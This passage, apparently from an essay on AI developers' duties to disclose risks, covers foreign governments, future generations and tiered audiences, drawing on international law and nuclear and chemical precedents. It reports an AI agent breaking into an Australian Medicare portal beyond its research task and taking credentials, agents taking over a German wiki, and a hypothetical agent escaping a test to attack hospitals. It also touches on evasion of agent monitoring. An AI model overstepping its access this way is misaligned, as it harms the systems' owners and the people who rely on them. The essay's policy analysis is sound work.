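A more ambitious argument would give foreigners a say in how Americans govern AI. According to the *all-affected principle*, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a part in making it. Goodin finds in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that this principle is hard to apply. Whom a decision affects depends on its outcome, so nobody can use its effects to choose the voters beforehand. If Americans vote to ban a dangerous model, for instance, patients in Melbourne may never be at risk from it.

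Goodin concludes that the principle has to cover everyone a decision *might* affect, which would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. He accepts this as the principle's logical result, although it would be very hard to put into practice.

Many people would take the same result as proof that the principle is wrong. If every adult in the world could vote on American AI law, Americans would cast about one vote in 20. Robert Nozick attacked the idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), using the example of a woman with four suitors. Her choice of husband greatly affects all four men, but nobody thinks they should vote on it.

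This objection is much stronger against sharing votes than against sharing information, because each vote counts for less as more people vote, while a warning is just as useful to a hospital when other hospitals read it too. The suitors have no vote, but if the woman has already decided to refuse one of them and learns that he is selling his house to move near her, she ought to tell him her decision.

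A developer can publish its general findings where anyone can read them, preferably in more than one language. It can't contact eight billion people individually, and most of them would ignore the message, so it should reserve direct warnings for people in any country who are in much more danger than average, such as those who run a vulnerable hospital system.

### What states must tell each other

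International law has required some warnings across borders since at least 1949. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who laid the mines, but it concluded that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge. It held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships.

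Albanian lookouts had reported the ships almost two hours before the first explosion. The court thought this was long enough to warn the ships, even if Albania had only just discovered the mines. Albania should also have announced the minefield to shipping in general. The court based these duties partly on "elementary considerations of humanity", which don't depend on a treaty or on shared institutions. The warning had to reach the people in danger, but Britain brought the case and won the compensation. The sailors' families could not have sued, because only states can bring cases in that court.

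Governments wrote a more detailed rule after the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant. That September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If an accident may send dangerous radiation across a border, the Convention requires the state where it happens to immediately notify the states that the accident may physically affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and then to send them information that could help limit the harm.

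The convention doesn't require anyone to tell the foreign public. A government that receives these details can normally use them as it likes, but not if the other state supplied them in confidence.

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, went further in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm. They cover lawful activities that risk significant physical harm in another country, including those with only a small chance of causing a disaster. Under the articles, a state that finds such a risk must notify the other state and wait up to six months for a reply before authorising the activity. Article 13 also requires states to inform the public likely to be affected and ask for its views. The Commission accepts in its commentary that information for people abroad may have to go through their own government if reaching them directly is impracticable.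 States may withhold industrial secrets and information vital to their national security.

| Source | Whom a state must tell | Does this include the foreign public? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corfu Channel judgment, 1949 | Approaching ships, and shipping in general | Only people at sea who may be in danger | Binds Albania and Britain, though lawyers cite its principles much more widely |
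| Nuclear notification convention, 1986 | States that may be physically affected, and the international agency | No | Binds the states that joined |
| International Law Commission's articles, 2001 | The state likely to be affected | Yes, those likely to be affected | Not a treaty, so they bind states only where they restate existing law |

It is unclear how far the 2001 articles would apply to AI. They cover harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", most obviously pollution. An attack that shuts down a hospital's ventilators kills people, but it crosses the border as data, and a government could argue that the articles were never meant to cover that.

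None of these rules binds an AI company directly, because all three place duties on states. The nuclear convention, for example, covers accidents at privately run reactors but requires the government to notify its neighbours. If the United States let a developer hide a danger to Australian hospitals, Australia might have a complaint against the United States. One of the two countries would have to pass its own law to put a duty on the developer.

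### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI gave an experimental internal model a set of research tasks. One was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. An agent running on the model tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal that another agency, Services Australia, runs for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

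Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November to reconstruct most of what followed. The dates are in Australian time, so the breach happened on 18 June in the United States.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
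| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
| 17 September | The responsible minister's advisers get a briefing |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out |
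| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. The public waited another 14 days, until Prime Minister Albanese announced it, as SBS News reported in *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The Australian government was therefore responsible for about a third of the six-week delay.

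Officials needed some of that time to check the email and close the portal. After they took it offline on 15 September, publicity could no longer help anyone attack it, but Australians waited nine more days to be told. The government had reasons to keep investigating. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* reports that three other government websites might have been affected. Officials were also asking why their own systems had missed the intrusion, a question that can make a government reluctant to speak.

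On 18 September, Garrett McDonald, the agency's head of information security, wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without "mutual agreement". Governments often have good reasons to take a few days to coordinate an announcement, but a developer that gives a foreign government an open-ended veto lets that government decide whether its citizens ever find out.

The first report also differed from OpenAI's later account. In its email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords, and a briefing for the minister on 18 September repeated this. Ten days later, OpenAI published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the apology listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved from Services Australia. OpenAI may have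 discovered this in the meantime. Officials needed the correction quickly because stolen credentials can give access to other systems.

### What OpenAI told the inquiry

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he began by apologising. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information".

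Albania had less than two hours to act, and the court still expected it to give a warning. The nuclear convention addresses this lack of time by having states report what they know at first and add to it later. OpenAI could have reported in the same way in August.

Kwon said OpenAI hadn't gone straight to ministers because people at the company saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* also reports his claim that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, which allowed it to alert the state government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours.

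According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. This shows how much Australia depended on the company. Services Australia had the most urgent claim to a warning because it owned the portal and could repair it. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read anyone's medical records, so patients had little to do in response. But as voters, they still had good reason to want to know that an outsider had got into a government health system unnoticed.

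OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome a law requiring them to report such incidents. The law should also say when the government has to tell the public. Europe already requires companies to report incidents, but outsiders may still learn little, as a case in Germany shows. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* notes that OpenAI publicly discussed its agents' takeover of a German wiki only after Reuters reported it. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when the report had arrived (Fortune, 2026), so Germans couldn't tell whether the company had reported on time.

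### Britain and the White House

OpenAI itself chose to delay telling Australia, but sometimes a developer's home government asks for the delay. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. The stated reason, CNA reported, was to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. A British official confirmed the Politico report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

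Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, and said publicly that only a set of American organisations could use it. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites a Bloomberg report that the company gave the institute no explanation.

The White House's argument resembles the case for an embargo, with one country's defenders going first. If nobody can use a model while American officials test it, foreigners lose little by waiting. They lose more if American organisations are already using it, because a misbehaving agent in Ohio can attack a computer in Leeds. Americans may lose too, because AISI was publishing test results when their own government's centre had stopped.

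The request was reportedly about access to the models. A developer that complied could still have sent British officials its own findings about any danger to Britain, or at least told them what it was withholding and for how long. The request also seems not to have been a legal order, which makes it a weaker excuse for silence about a serious risk.

The restriction didn't last long. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) says the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had changed its mind. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes Narayan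 as saying Britain had spent weeks working with the US government and the developers "to retain access".

When asked how durable the arrangement was, Narayan said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain has close ties to Washington and the best-funded institute of its kind. Most countries have neither, and would find it much harder to get such a decision reversed.

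### Which government, and is it enough?

A confidential report to a developer's home government does little to settle what the developer owes people abroad. Even if citizens can authorise their officials to keep secrets from them, foreigners have given those officials no such authority. Australians, for example, have no representative who could change SB 53's secrecy rules, and the Act doesn't list any foreign authority among those that officials may share incident reports with.

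Telling the *foreign* government is better, because its citizens may be able to hold it to account. But this works well only if that government is willing and able to use the warning for their benefit.

A weak government may want to act on a disclosure but be unable to. Narayan (2026) recalled in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that early British laws on child labour achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them until it created a factory inspectorate in 1833. A health ministry with no security staff may likewise be unable to act on a technical report. Even Services Australia, which has a round-the-clock security centre, took five days to confirm what OpenAI had told it.

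Goodin's essay on fellow countrymen suggests who should then step in. He sees special duties to compatriots mainly as a way of dividing up duties that everyone has to everyone. Normally each state looks after its own people, but if a state can't, the responsibility passes to others who can. For a developer, this could mean warning the hospitals directly or paying somebody to help them install a repair. Other governments could also help. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham is opening up AISI's expertise to other countries.

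A hostile government may use a warning to attack others as well as to protect its own people. If a developer tells such a government how to break into hospital software, officials there could protect their own hospitals and attack those in other countries. The software's maker can avoid this by sending the repair to hospitals in every country on the same day. Patients in the hostile country are then as safe as patients elsewhere, and their government gets no head start.

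An unaccountable government may withhold a warning from its people. On 1 May 1986, five days after the Chernobyl explosion, the Soviet authorities held the usual May Day parade in Kyiv, about 100 kilometres from the reactor. A confidential warning from a foreign government would not have helped the families in the street, because the authorities already knew about the accident. If a developer has good reason to expect a government to withhold a warning, it should publish the warning or send it to people who can spread it, such as local doctors and journalists.

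Companies aren't well placed to judge governments, and they would be tempted to judge those that regulate them strictly too harshly. A developer can avoid most of these judgements by following the same procedure in every country. It would contact the organisation at risk and the national government at the same time, and set a date for telling the public, which neither could postpone indefinitely.

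### The objection from rivalry

Governments that see AI as a contest will dislike this procedure. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's call for international guardrails with President Trump's priority of winning the AI race against China. The objection can be put as follows:

1. Some states are rivals, and AI may decide which of them is stronger.
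2. What a developer discloses to people in a rival state also reaches that state's government.
3. The rival can use it to improve its own AI or to find weaknesses in other countries' defences.
4. So developers shouldn't disclose risks to people in rival states.

The third premise is true of some information. A developer that publishes its training methods or a working attack helps its competitors and possibly their countries' armies. But a rival learns very little about how to build a better model from the general finding that a model sometimes breaks into outside systems. The rival may even test its own models more carefully as a result, which would make Americans safer too.

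States have exchanged such warnings under much worse conditions. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union, each with thousands of nuclear weapons, agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set one off and create a risk of war. Neither had to explain how its weapons worked. Each had a selfish reason to agree, because a rival that misunderstands an accident may retaliate. If an AI agent escaped from an American company's test and attacked a Chinese hospital, China could mistake this for an attack by the American government. A prompt message from the company might prevent retaliation.

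An official who objects that openness will be one-sided is harder to answer. American companies might warn Chinese hospitals while Chinese companies tell Americans nothing. A government can reasonably make some kinds of cooperation, such as early access to test results or help with repairs, conditional on getting something back. It is much less reasonable to do this with a warning of serious danger, because a patient in Wuhan has a claim to the warning based on what the American model may do to her, and she has no control over what her government or its companies disclose.

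## Can a warning be owed to people not yet born?

A patient in Wuhan can read a warning today if somebody sends her one. A person born in 2045 can't, though a model released this year may still be dangerous when she is 15. Many of the people who will be alive in 2060 are alive already and can have claims like anyone else's. For those who aren't, there are three objections to saying that a developer owes them a warning:

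1. They can't receive a message now.
2. They don't exist, so there is nobody to hold a claim.
3. Different choices now would lead to different people being born, so future people can't complain about a choice without which they would never have lived.

### Duties that fall due later

A duty can arise long before anyone can perform it. Suppose a grandmother leaves money in trust for grandchildren who haven't been born. The trustee can't pay them yet, but he already has a duty not to spend the money, and he must pay each grandchild at 18. A developer could similarly have a duty to keep a record now and hand it over later, which answers the first objection.

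The philosopher Joel Feinberg replied to the second objection in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974). He argued that future people will have interests, and that we can harm those interests now even though we don't know whose they will be. Their claim on us depends on their eventually existing, so nobody has a right to be born. Suppose a man hides a bomb in a school with a timer set for ten years, and it kills a class of six-year-olds. He clearly wronged those children, even though none of them had been conceived when he set the timer.

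Feinberg's reply suits the interest theory of rights. A will theorist could say the claim begins only when the person is old enough to insist on it. But a developer that destroys its records in 2031 will be unable to meet a claim that begins in 2060. That doesn't excuse the developer, just as people who know a debt will fall due next year aren't excused from paying it if they throw away their money in the meantime.

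A harder problem is who would have the duty in 2060, when the developer may no longer exist. A court can replace a trustee who dies, but a bankrupt company's files may disappear. A developer that takes the duty seriously therefore has a reason to give copies of its files to an institution likely to outlast it.

### The non-identity problem

The third objection comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who set out the *non-identity problem* in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose a developer releases a model now instead of spending a year making it safer. A couple meet at a company that would never have started without the early release, and in 2045 they have a daughter, Mira. In 2060 a power station that still runs on the model fails and injures her.

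If the developer had waited, Mira's parents would never have met and she would not exist. As long as her life is worth living, the early release hasn't made her worse off. The release seems careless, but it is hard to explain how it harmed her. Parfit thought such a choice could be wrong even if it was worse for nobody in particular, but then it would not wrong Mira.

The problem does much less to weaken a person's claim to be told about a danger that persists. By 2060 Mira exists, whatever the developer did before her birth. If somebody who knows about the fault keeps quiet, she may be injured. If they speak up, she can stay away from the power station or press its owner to repair it. She is the same girl in both cases, and she is worse off if they keep quiet.

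The reply is weaker if the developer destroyed the record before Mira was born. Keeping and publishing it might also have changed who met whom, and so whether she was born at all. But people can have a complaint about an act even if it left them no worse off overall. In James Woodward's *The Non-Identity Problem* (1986), an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes. The refusal saved his life, but it still wronged him. If Mira has a claim to know about dangers that other people have left her, ignoring that claim could wrong her in the same way.

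### Marking nuclear waste for 10,000 years

A developer could warn future people directly, preserve records for them, or inform living people who can act for them. People who bury nuclear waste have had to consider all three options.

The US government buries waste from making nuclear weapons in salt more than 2,000 feet down at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, about 26 miles east of Carlsbad, New Mexico. Federal rules cover the site's safety for 10,000 years after it closes. The most likely way for radiation to escape is that somebody drills into the site without knowing what is there. *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) describes how Sandia National Laboratories asked four teams of experts to imagine who might live nearby before it designed a warning. Two of the teams advised against marking the site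 because markers might attract curious visitors.

Sandia then asked 13 specialists, including linguists, anthropologists, astronomers and an artist, to design markers. *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) reports that the specialists worked in two teams, and that both thought there was a moral imperative to mark the site. Team B argued that people have a right to know what their actions may do. It also warned that if future people found part of the message untrue, they might not believe the rest.

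Team A wanted the place itself to feel threatening. It proposed jagged banks of earth around an empty central area, with inscriptions in Navajo and the six official languages of the United Nations, and a blank space where a later society could add its own language. Drawings of faces would show horror and sickness. Buried rooms would hold stone slabs carved with more detailed information, and their entrances would be too small for anyone to remove a slab intact. The team put less trust in pictures of activities, because we can recognise the animals in ancient cave paintings without knowing what the painters meant.

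Team B relied more on pictures and didn't try to frighten anyone. It proposed banks about 30 feet high around granite pillars and a central stone structure, with small inscribed objects buried where a digger would find them. Both teams included a periodic table to identify the waste and a star chart to help readers work out its age.

The teams then estimated how well their own designs would work. The table multiplies Team B's estimate of the chance that its markers would survive by its estimate of the chance that people drilling for water would understand the surviving markers.

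| Technology of the future society | After 500 years | After 2,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| More advanced than today's | 81% | 77% | 84% |
| Similar to today's | 81% | 68% | 48% |
| Less advanced than today's | 72% | 49% | 12% |

These figures are judgements that nobody can check, and the experts disagreed widely. Team A's six members separately estimated the chance that water drillers with today's technology would understand surviving markers after 10,000 years, and their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. For a less advanced society, three of the six put the chance at 1%.

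Neither team estimated whether people who understood the warning would obey it. Team A considered its job complete once people understood, because anyone who drilled after that would be doing so deliberately. This is a plausible account of when a duty to warn has been met. It is also demanding, because an accurate inscription would not be enough if nobody could read it.

### From markers to archives

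Sandia's markers had to work without human attention, since planners expected active control of the site to last only about 100 years after closure. More recent work tries to keep people involved for longer. *Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory Across Generations* (2019), from an international project run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, explains that repositories should isolate waste without human help, but that society should still oversee them so that people don't forget them. Markers are one tool among several, along with archives, cultural heritage and international arrangements, so that if one fails another may survive.

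The Nuclear Energy Agency also proposed a "Set of Essential Records" for each repository. Archivists would choose the documents that later generations would need to understand the site and make decisions about it. This is a more generous aim than keeping drillers out, because people with the records could decide to repair the repository or move the waste. An expert group is still looking for new ways to pass on awareness of high-level waste (Nuclear Energy Agency, 2025).

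An AI developer has a much easier task than Sandia's teams, at least if the warning only has to last until 2060. English will have changed little by then, and national archives will probably still exist. But Mira might be left with millions of lines of test logs and no software to open them. A developer could do what the nuclear planners recommend and keep a short, plain account of the danger together with the detailed evidence for it.

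### How long must AI developers keep their records?

California's SB 53 allows developers to redact the safety documents they publish but requires them to keep the redacted information for five years. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same rule. Earlier texts in both states would have required developers to keep some records for longer. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, counted the five years from the end of a model's use. New York's earlier text, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), did the same and also covered test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. On 27 March 2026 the governor signed an amendment that replaced that text, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI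 Models*.

| Text | What the developer must keep | For how long | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Full safety protocol | While the model is available, plus five years | Vetoed in 2024 |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text | Full safety protocol and repeatable test records | While the model is deployed, plus five years | Replaced in March 2026 |
| SB 53 (California) | Information redacted from published documents | Five years | In force |
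| RAISE Act, as amended | Information redacted from published documents | Five years | In effect from 1 January 2027 |

Suppose a developer releases a model in 2027 and withdraws it in 2035. Under New York's 2025 text, it would have had to keep the test records until 2040, five years after withdrawal. Neither current law specifies when its five-year period begins. If the period begins at publication, the developer could in 2032 delete the material it redacted from the release documents, while customers were still using the model.

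The current rules also cover only what a developer removes from a document it publishes, not a worrying result it never included. Neither law requires the developer to publish the redacted passages after the five years. State officials may keep incident reports for longer, but those reports are exempt from public-records law with no end date.

A better rule would require developers to deposit a complete copy of their AI safety records with an independent archive, which would open it on a date fixed in advance. The US National Archives similarly releases census returns 72 years after the count. Safety records would usually need a much shorter term, perhaps ten years, so that the people who made the decisions are still around to answer for them. The archive could keep methods of attack sealed for longer.

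Developers may write less down if they expect their records to be published, so the law would have to specify which records they must create, as New York's 2025 text did for tests. A central archive would also attract spies, which is a good reason to leave out model weights and working attacks that future readers don't need.

### What a late record can do

In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, wrote in an internal memo that nicotine was addictive. The public read it in 1994, after somebody leaked the company's papers. A woman born in 1964, the year after the memo, could have been smoking for 14 years by then if she had started at 16.

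The US Surgeon General had declared nicotine addictive in 1988, so by 1994 the memo added little to what she could know about the danger. But she learned from it that the company had known before she was born. She could blame particular people instead of her weak will, and legislators could judge how far to trust the industry's assurances. Under a five-year retention rule, the company could have destroyed the memo in 1968.

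The memo came too late to prevent her addiction or inform her decision to start smoking. Similarly, a record that an archive opens in 2060 could help Mira avoid a danger that still exists, but it could not prevent an injury she had already suffered.

Nothing the developer does now can obtain Mira's consent to the release, because she hasn't been born. But people alive today can still prevent the harm. Officials can delay the release, for example, and engineers can keep the model out of power stations. If the developer tells none of them and seals its findings until 2060, Mira may get an honest explanation for an injury that they could have prevented.

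## How can the same information be divided among several audiences?

A developer can vary how much detail it gives each audience, so that one person gets the full method of an attack and another gets a one-sentence description. It can also tell different people at different times, and tell some of them nothing. This approach, called *tiered disclosure*, lets a company share some information with patients and voters even if it can't safely tell them everything.

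### Governments, rivals and experts

Kolt and colleagues divide information mainly by recipient. In their cybersecurity examples, only governments would learn where a developer trains its models and which known flaws remain in the software it uses. Governments, rival developers and independent experts would all learn how a model performed in safety tests and whether it can find and exploit software flaws. A report on a dangerous incident would describe what happened but not how the developer built the model. A developer could also limit reports of the most dangerous abilities to certain officials, and remove its name from embarrassing reports before rivals see them.

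The scheme rewards companies for joining because they must contribute reports to receive any, but it could hurt users who had no say in whether their supplier joined. If a company outside the scheme has a model with a dangerous behaviour that members have reported, its users may go unprotected. Serious warnings should therefore go to every developer whose model may be affected.

The categories sometimes overlap, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge. A technique for making a model follow instructions is a safeguard, which a company should share with rivals, but it is also part of how the company builds its model, which it should disclose only to governments. Kolt and colleagues also leave open when each recipient should be told, and they don't include the public among the recipients.

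### Models used inside the company

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes the public among the audiences for disclosure. It covers models that a developer uses for work that shapes its own research or infrastructure, such as writing training code or testing other models. Customers may also have access to some of these models.

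| Subject | Examples of what to disclose | How to divide it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research skills; share of computing power they use | Regulators and auditors learn how the models are related first, and the public after a short delay; computing figures may stay private |
| Use | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction; how much of their work people review | The public gets a summary; trusted outsiders learn exactly where the company uses them |
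| Safeguards | How the company monitors the models; whether it has tried to defeat its own monitoring | The public gets a general account; outsiders with secure access get details that could help someone evade the monitoring |
| Governance | Which uses the company forbids; who has access; what it will do if a model misbehaves | The public gets a summary; regulators and trusted outsiders get sensitive details, such as audits |

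Charnock and colleagues would have a company start by disclosing four things: how its internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, what safeguards exist, which worrying behaviours it monitors and how it would respond to them, and how many changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. They want a public report and a more detailed private one every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly.

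For now, though, they would let companies, which have the most to lose from publication, decide which details go into which report. California keeps confidential the summaries it collects of risk from internal use, so officials there couldn't publish them to make up for what companies leave out of their public reports.

### A timetable for the hospital-software case

Suppose the developer postpones its release from day 28 to day 56. The software makers need until day 42 to finish the repair, and hospitals need two more weeks to install it.

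| Day | Recipient | What they receive | What the developer leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software makers | The flaws, how the model exploits them, and a proposed repair | Unrelated test results |
| 1 | Regulator | Both findings, the test records and the new release date | Working attack code, unless the regulator needs it to check the findings |
| 7 | Public | News that an unreleased model can break into software that essential services use, and a promise of a fuller account on day 56 | Which services and which software |
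| 14 | Hospitals | Which systems are at risk and how to isolate them | How the attack works |
| 42 | Hospitals | The repair, from the software makers | How the attack works |
| 56 | Users | How often the model acts outside its instructions, and on which tasks | Technical details of the hospital flaws |
| 56 | Public | What the danger was, how long it lasted and what the regulator did | Details that would help someone attack a hospital without the repair |
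| 72 | Public | Technical details of the repaired flaws | Working attack code |

The developer's staff should hear about the model's behaviour on day 1, because they already use it. Customers can wait until day 56, when they first get access, but they need the warning before they give the model a task. The notice on day 7 gives voters enough information to start asking the regulator questions. The regulator gets the most information because it has to check the findings and whether the shorter versions represent them fairly.

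The developer should abandon the timetable if attackers start using the flaws on, say, day 20. Silence would then mainly protect the attackers, so the developer should immediately tell hospitals what to disconnect and tell the public why.

### Chemical reading rooms

The United States has divided information about chemical accidents in a similar way since 2000. Under the Clean Air Act, more than 15,000 facilities had to estimate how far the effects of hypothetical accidents, including a worst case, would spread. The EPA planned to put the results online. The FBI and other agencies objected that anyone in the world could then search anonymously for a plant to attack. In August 1999 Congress closed the data to ordinary public-records requests for at least a year. Congress also told the President to assess the risk of terrorism and the accidents that publicity might prevent, and then write rules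 on access.

Those rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000), require at least 50 reading rooms around the country. Visitors can read a paper copy and take notes, but they can't photocopy it or take it away. Anyone who shows photo identification and signs in can read about up to ten facilities a month, wherever they are located, as well as all the facilities that could affect the area where the visitor lives or works. Online, people can enter an address and learn whether it may lie in a facility's danger zone.

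Officials get fuller access to the documents for their work but commit a crime if they publish them without authority. Local officials may still tell residents the results, as long as they don't use the format of the original documents or the EPA's database.

The Department of Justice and EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000) explains that the agencies were less worried about individual facts than about a complete, searchable collection that people could use anonymously. They allowed handwritten notes because notes lack the authority of a government document and take a long time to turn into a database.

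Critics pointed out that people use information more when it is easy to get, according to the government's own study, so restricting it to reading rooms would lose much of the benefit. The agencies replied that the law required them to reduce the danger from both accidents and attacks, and that a deliberate release could be far worse than an accidental one. The agencies didn't have enough data to estimate how many lives either approach would save.

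Few people have used the reading rooms. According to the EPA's *Statement Supporting the Renewal of Information Collection*, visits fell from 227 in one three-year period to 76 in 2016–2018, and then to about 30 in the next three years, when the pandemic disrupted the rooms. The EPA's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information*, a later statement, gives 36 visits for 2022–2024, or 12 a year. The EPA contacted several state and local agencies that held the data, and none had recorded a visit. The online address check was used more, with 349 enquiries in 2019.

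These figures support the critics but are inconclusive. The EPA attributes the decline partly to a right-to-know website, and one journalist's visit could inform a whole town. The figures also can't show whether the restrictions prevented an attack.

The government can also withdraw the forms of public disclosure that are easy to use. Grist's *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* reports that in 2025 the EPA discontinued a tool for finding hazardous facilities by ZIP code. By early March 2026 the agency had proposed to remove the map from another public tool and limit searches to a county or a facility's name, according to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026). It also proposed to stop requiring facilities to give the public hazard information on request. A law on AI disclosure should therefore specify what information the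 public gets and how easily people can search it.

AI developers could adapt the address check. A hospital would enter the names and versions of its software and learn whether any of it was at risk. It would have to prove its identity first, because an attacker could otherwise try one product after another. The ban on photocopying hinders somebody who wants data on thousands of plants, but it would be less useful for AI because a skilled reader may remember an attack method after seeing it once.

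### When a true summary misleads

Suppose a developer tests its model on 980 office tasks and 20 hacking tasks, and the model acts outside its instructions in ten tasks of each kind. The developer removes the hacking tests from the public version of the results for security reasons, which leaves a failure rate of 1%. That is correct for the office tasks, but the rate on the hacking tasks was 50%. A hospital that relied on the public version might give the model access to its network, whereas with no public version it would at least know that it had to ask.

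Developers can remedy the gaps left by redaction by stating what they withheld and why. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) reviewed draft AI laws in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois. All four would have required companies to describe and justify their redactions as far as they could without defeating their purpose.

But a developer could follow such a rule by writing "we removed some hacking tests for security reasons", and the hospital would still think that 1% was typical. The developer should add that the model did much worse on the removed tests. Attackers would learn very little from this, and the hospital would know not to rely on the published figure.

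### Trade secrets that nobody checks

A company can claim almost any information as a trade secret if it keeps the information secret and the secrecy is commercially valuable. Hattingh notes that even the fact that a developer has achieved a particular ability could qualify. If a developer invented a better safety test that rivals could copy once they knew the basic idea, it might lawfully redact the whole test, and readers then couldn't judge whether the test was any good. A company could also call something a trade secret mainly because it was embarrassing.

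The bills Hattingh reviewed had no procedure for challenging trade secret claims. He proposes barring companies from redacting a trade secret if the public needs it to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risk. Companies would also send their redactions and reasons to the state's attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing the company's side. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already let officials challenge secrecy claims and let members of the public petition for a challenge.

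Confidentiality claims could also expire. Under a 2016 amendment to the main US law on chemicals, many claims lapse after ten years unless the company justifies them again and the EPA approves an extension. The first were due to lapse in June 2026, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Recent Federal Developments For March 2026* (2026). Ten years would be too long for AI under current state laws, which require developers to keep redacted passages for only five years, so the passages might no longer exist when the claim lapsed.

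Legislators have a reason to act early on disclosure. The US Constitution protects trade secrets as property, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that the government could not freely publish data that a pesticide maker had submitted under a promise of secrecy. The company had no such protection for data it submitted after the law stopped promising secrecy. Hattingh fears that if AI laws let companies redact every trade secret, companies will later argue that they had a reasonable expectation of permanent secrecy.

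### When the two versions disagree

A developer might tell the regulator that its model broke into hospital software in a test, and tell the public that it has "no evidence of a serious risk to critical services". The public can't detect the contradiction because it sees only one version. An official might notice it, but confidentiality rules may forbid her from saying so publicly.

Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders would find the reports hard to verify. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators can later use their published safety frameworks against them. The frameworks deter a company only if somebody compares them with what the company knew, and vague wording makes that comparison harder. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their safety frameworks over time without clearly explaining why.

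Developers could avoid many contradictions by writing the confidential report first and making the public version only by deleting passages. Charnock and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that developers save work by basing public reports on the confidential ones they already send to regulators. Every sentence in the public version would then also appear in the confidential one, although deletions could still mislead readers.

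An independent reviewer should therefore read both versions and publish a short statement on whether the public one gives a fair impression. Developers have already given outsiders the access this would require. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found new weaknesses.

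The regulator should choose the reviewer, because a reviewer who depends on the developer for future work has a reason to be lenient. The reviewer should also be free to say, without the developer's permission, that the public version is misleading, even if she can't reveal the details.

### Facts that cannot be divided

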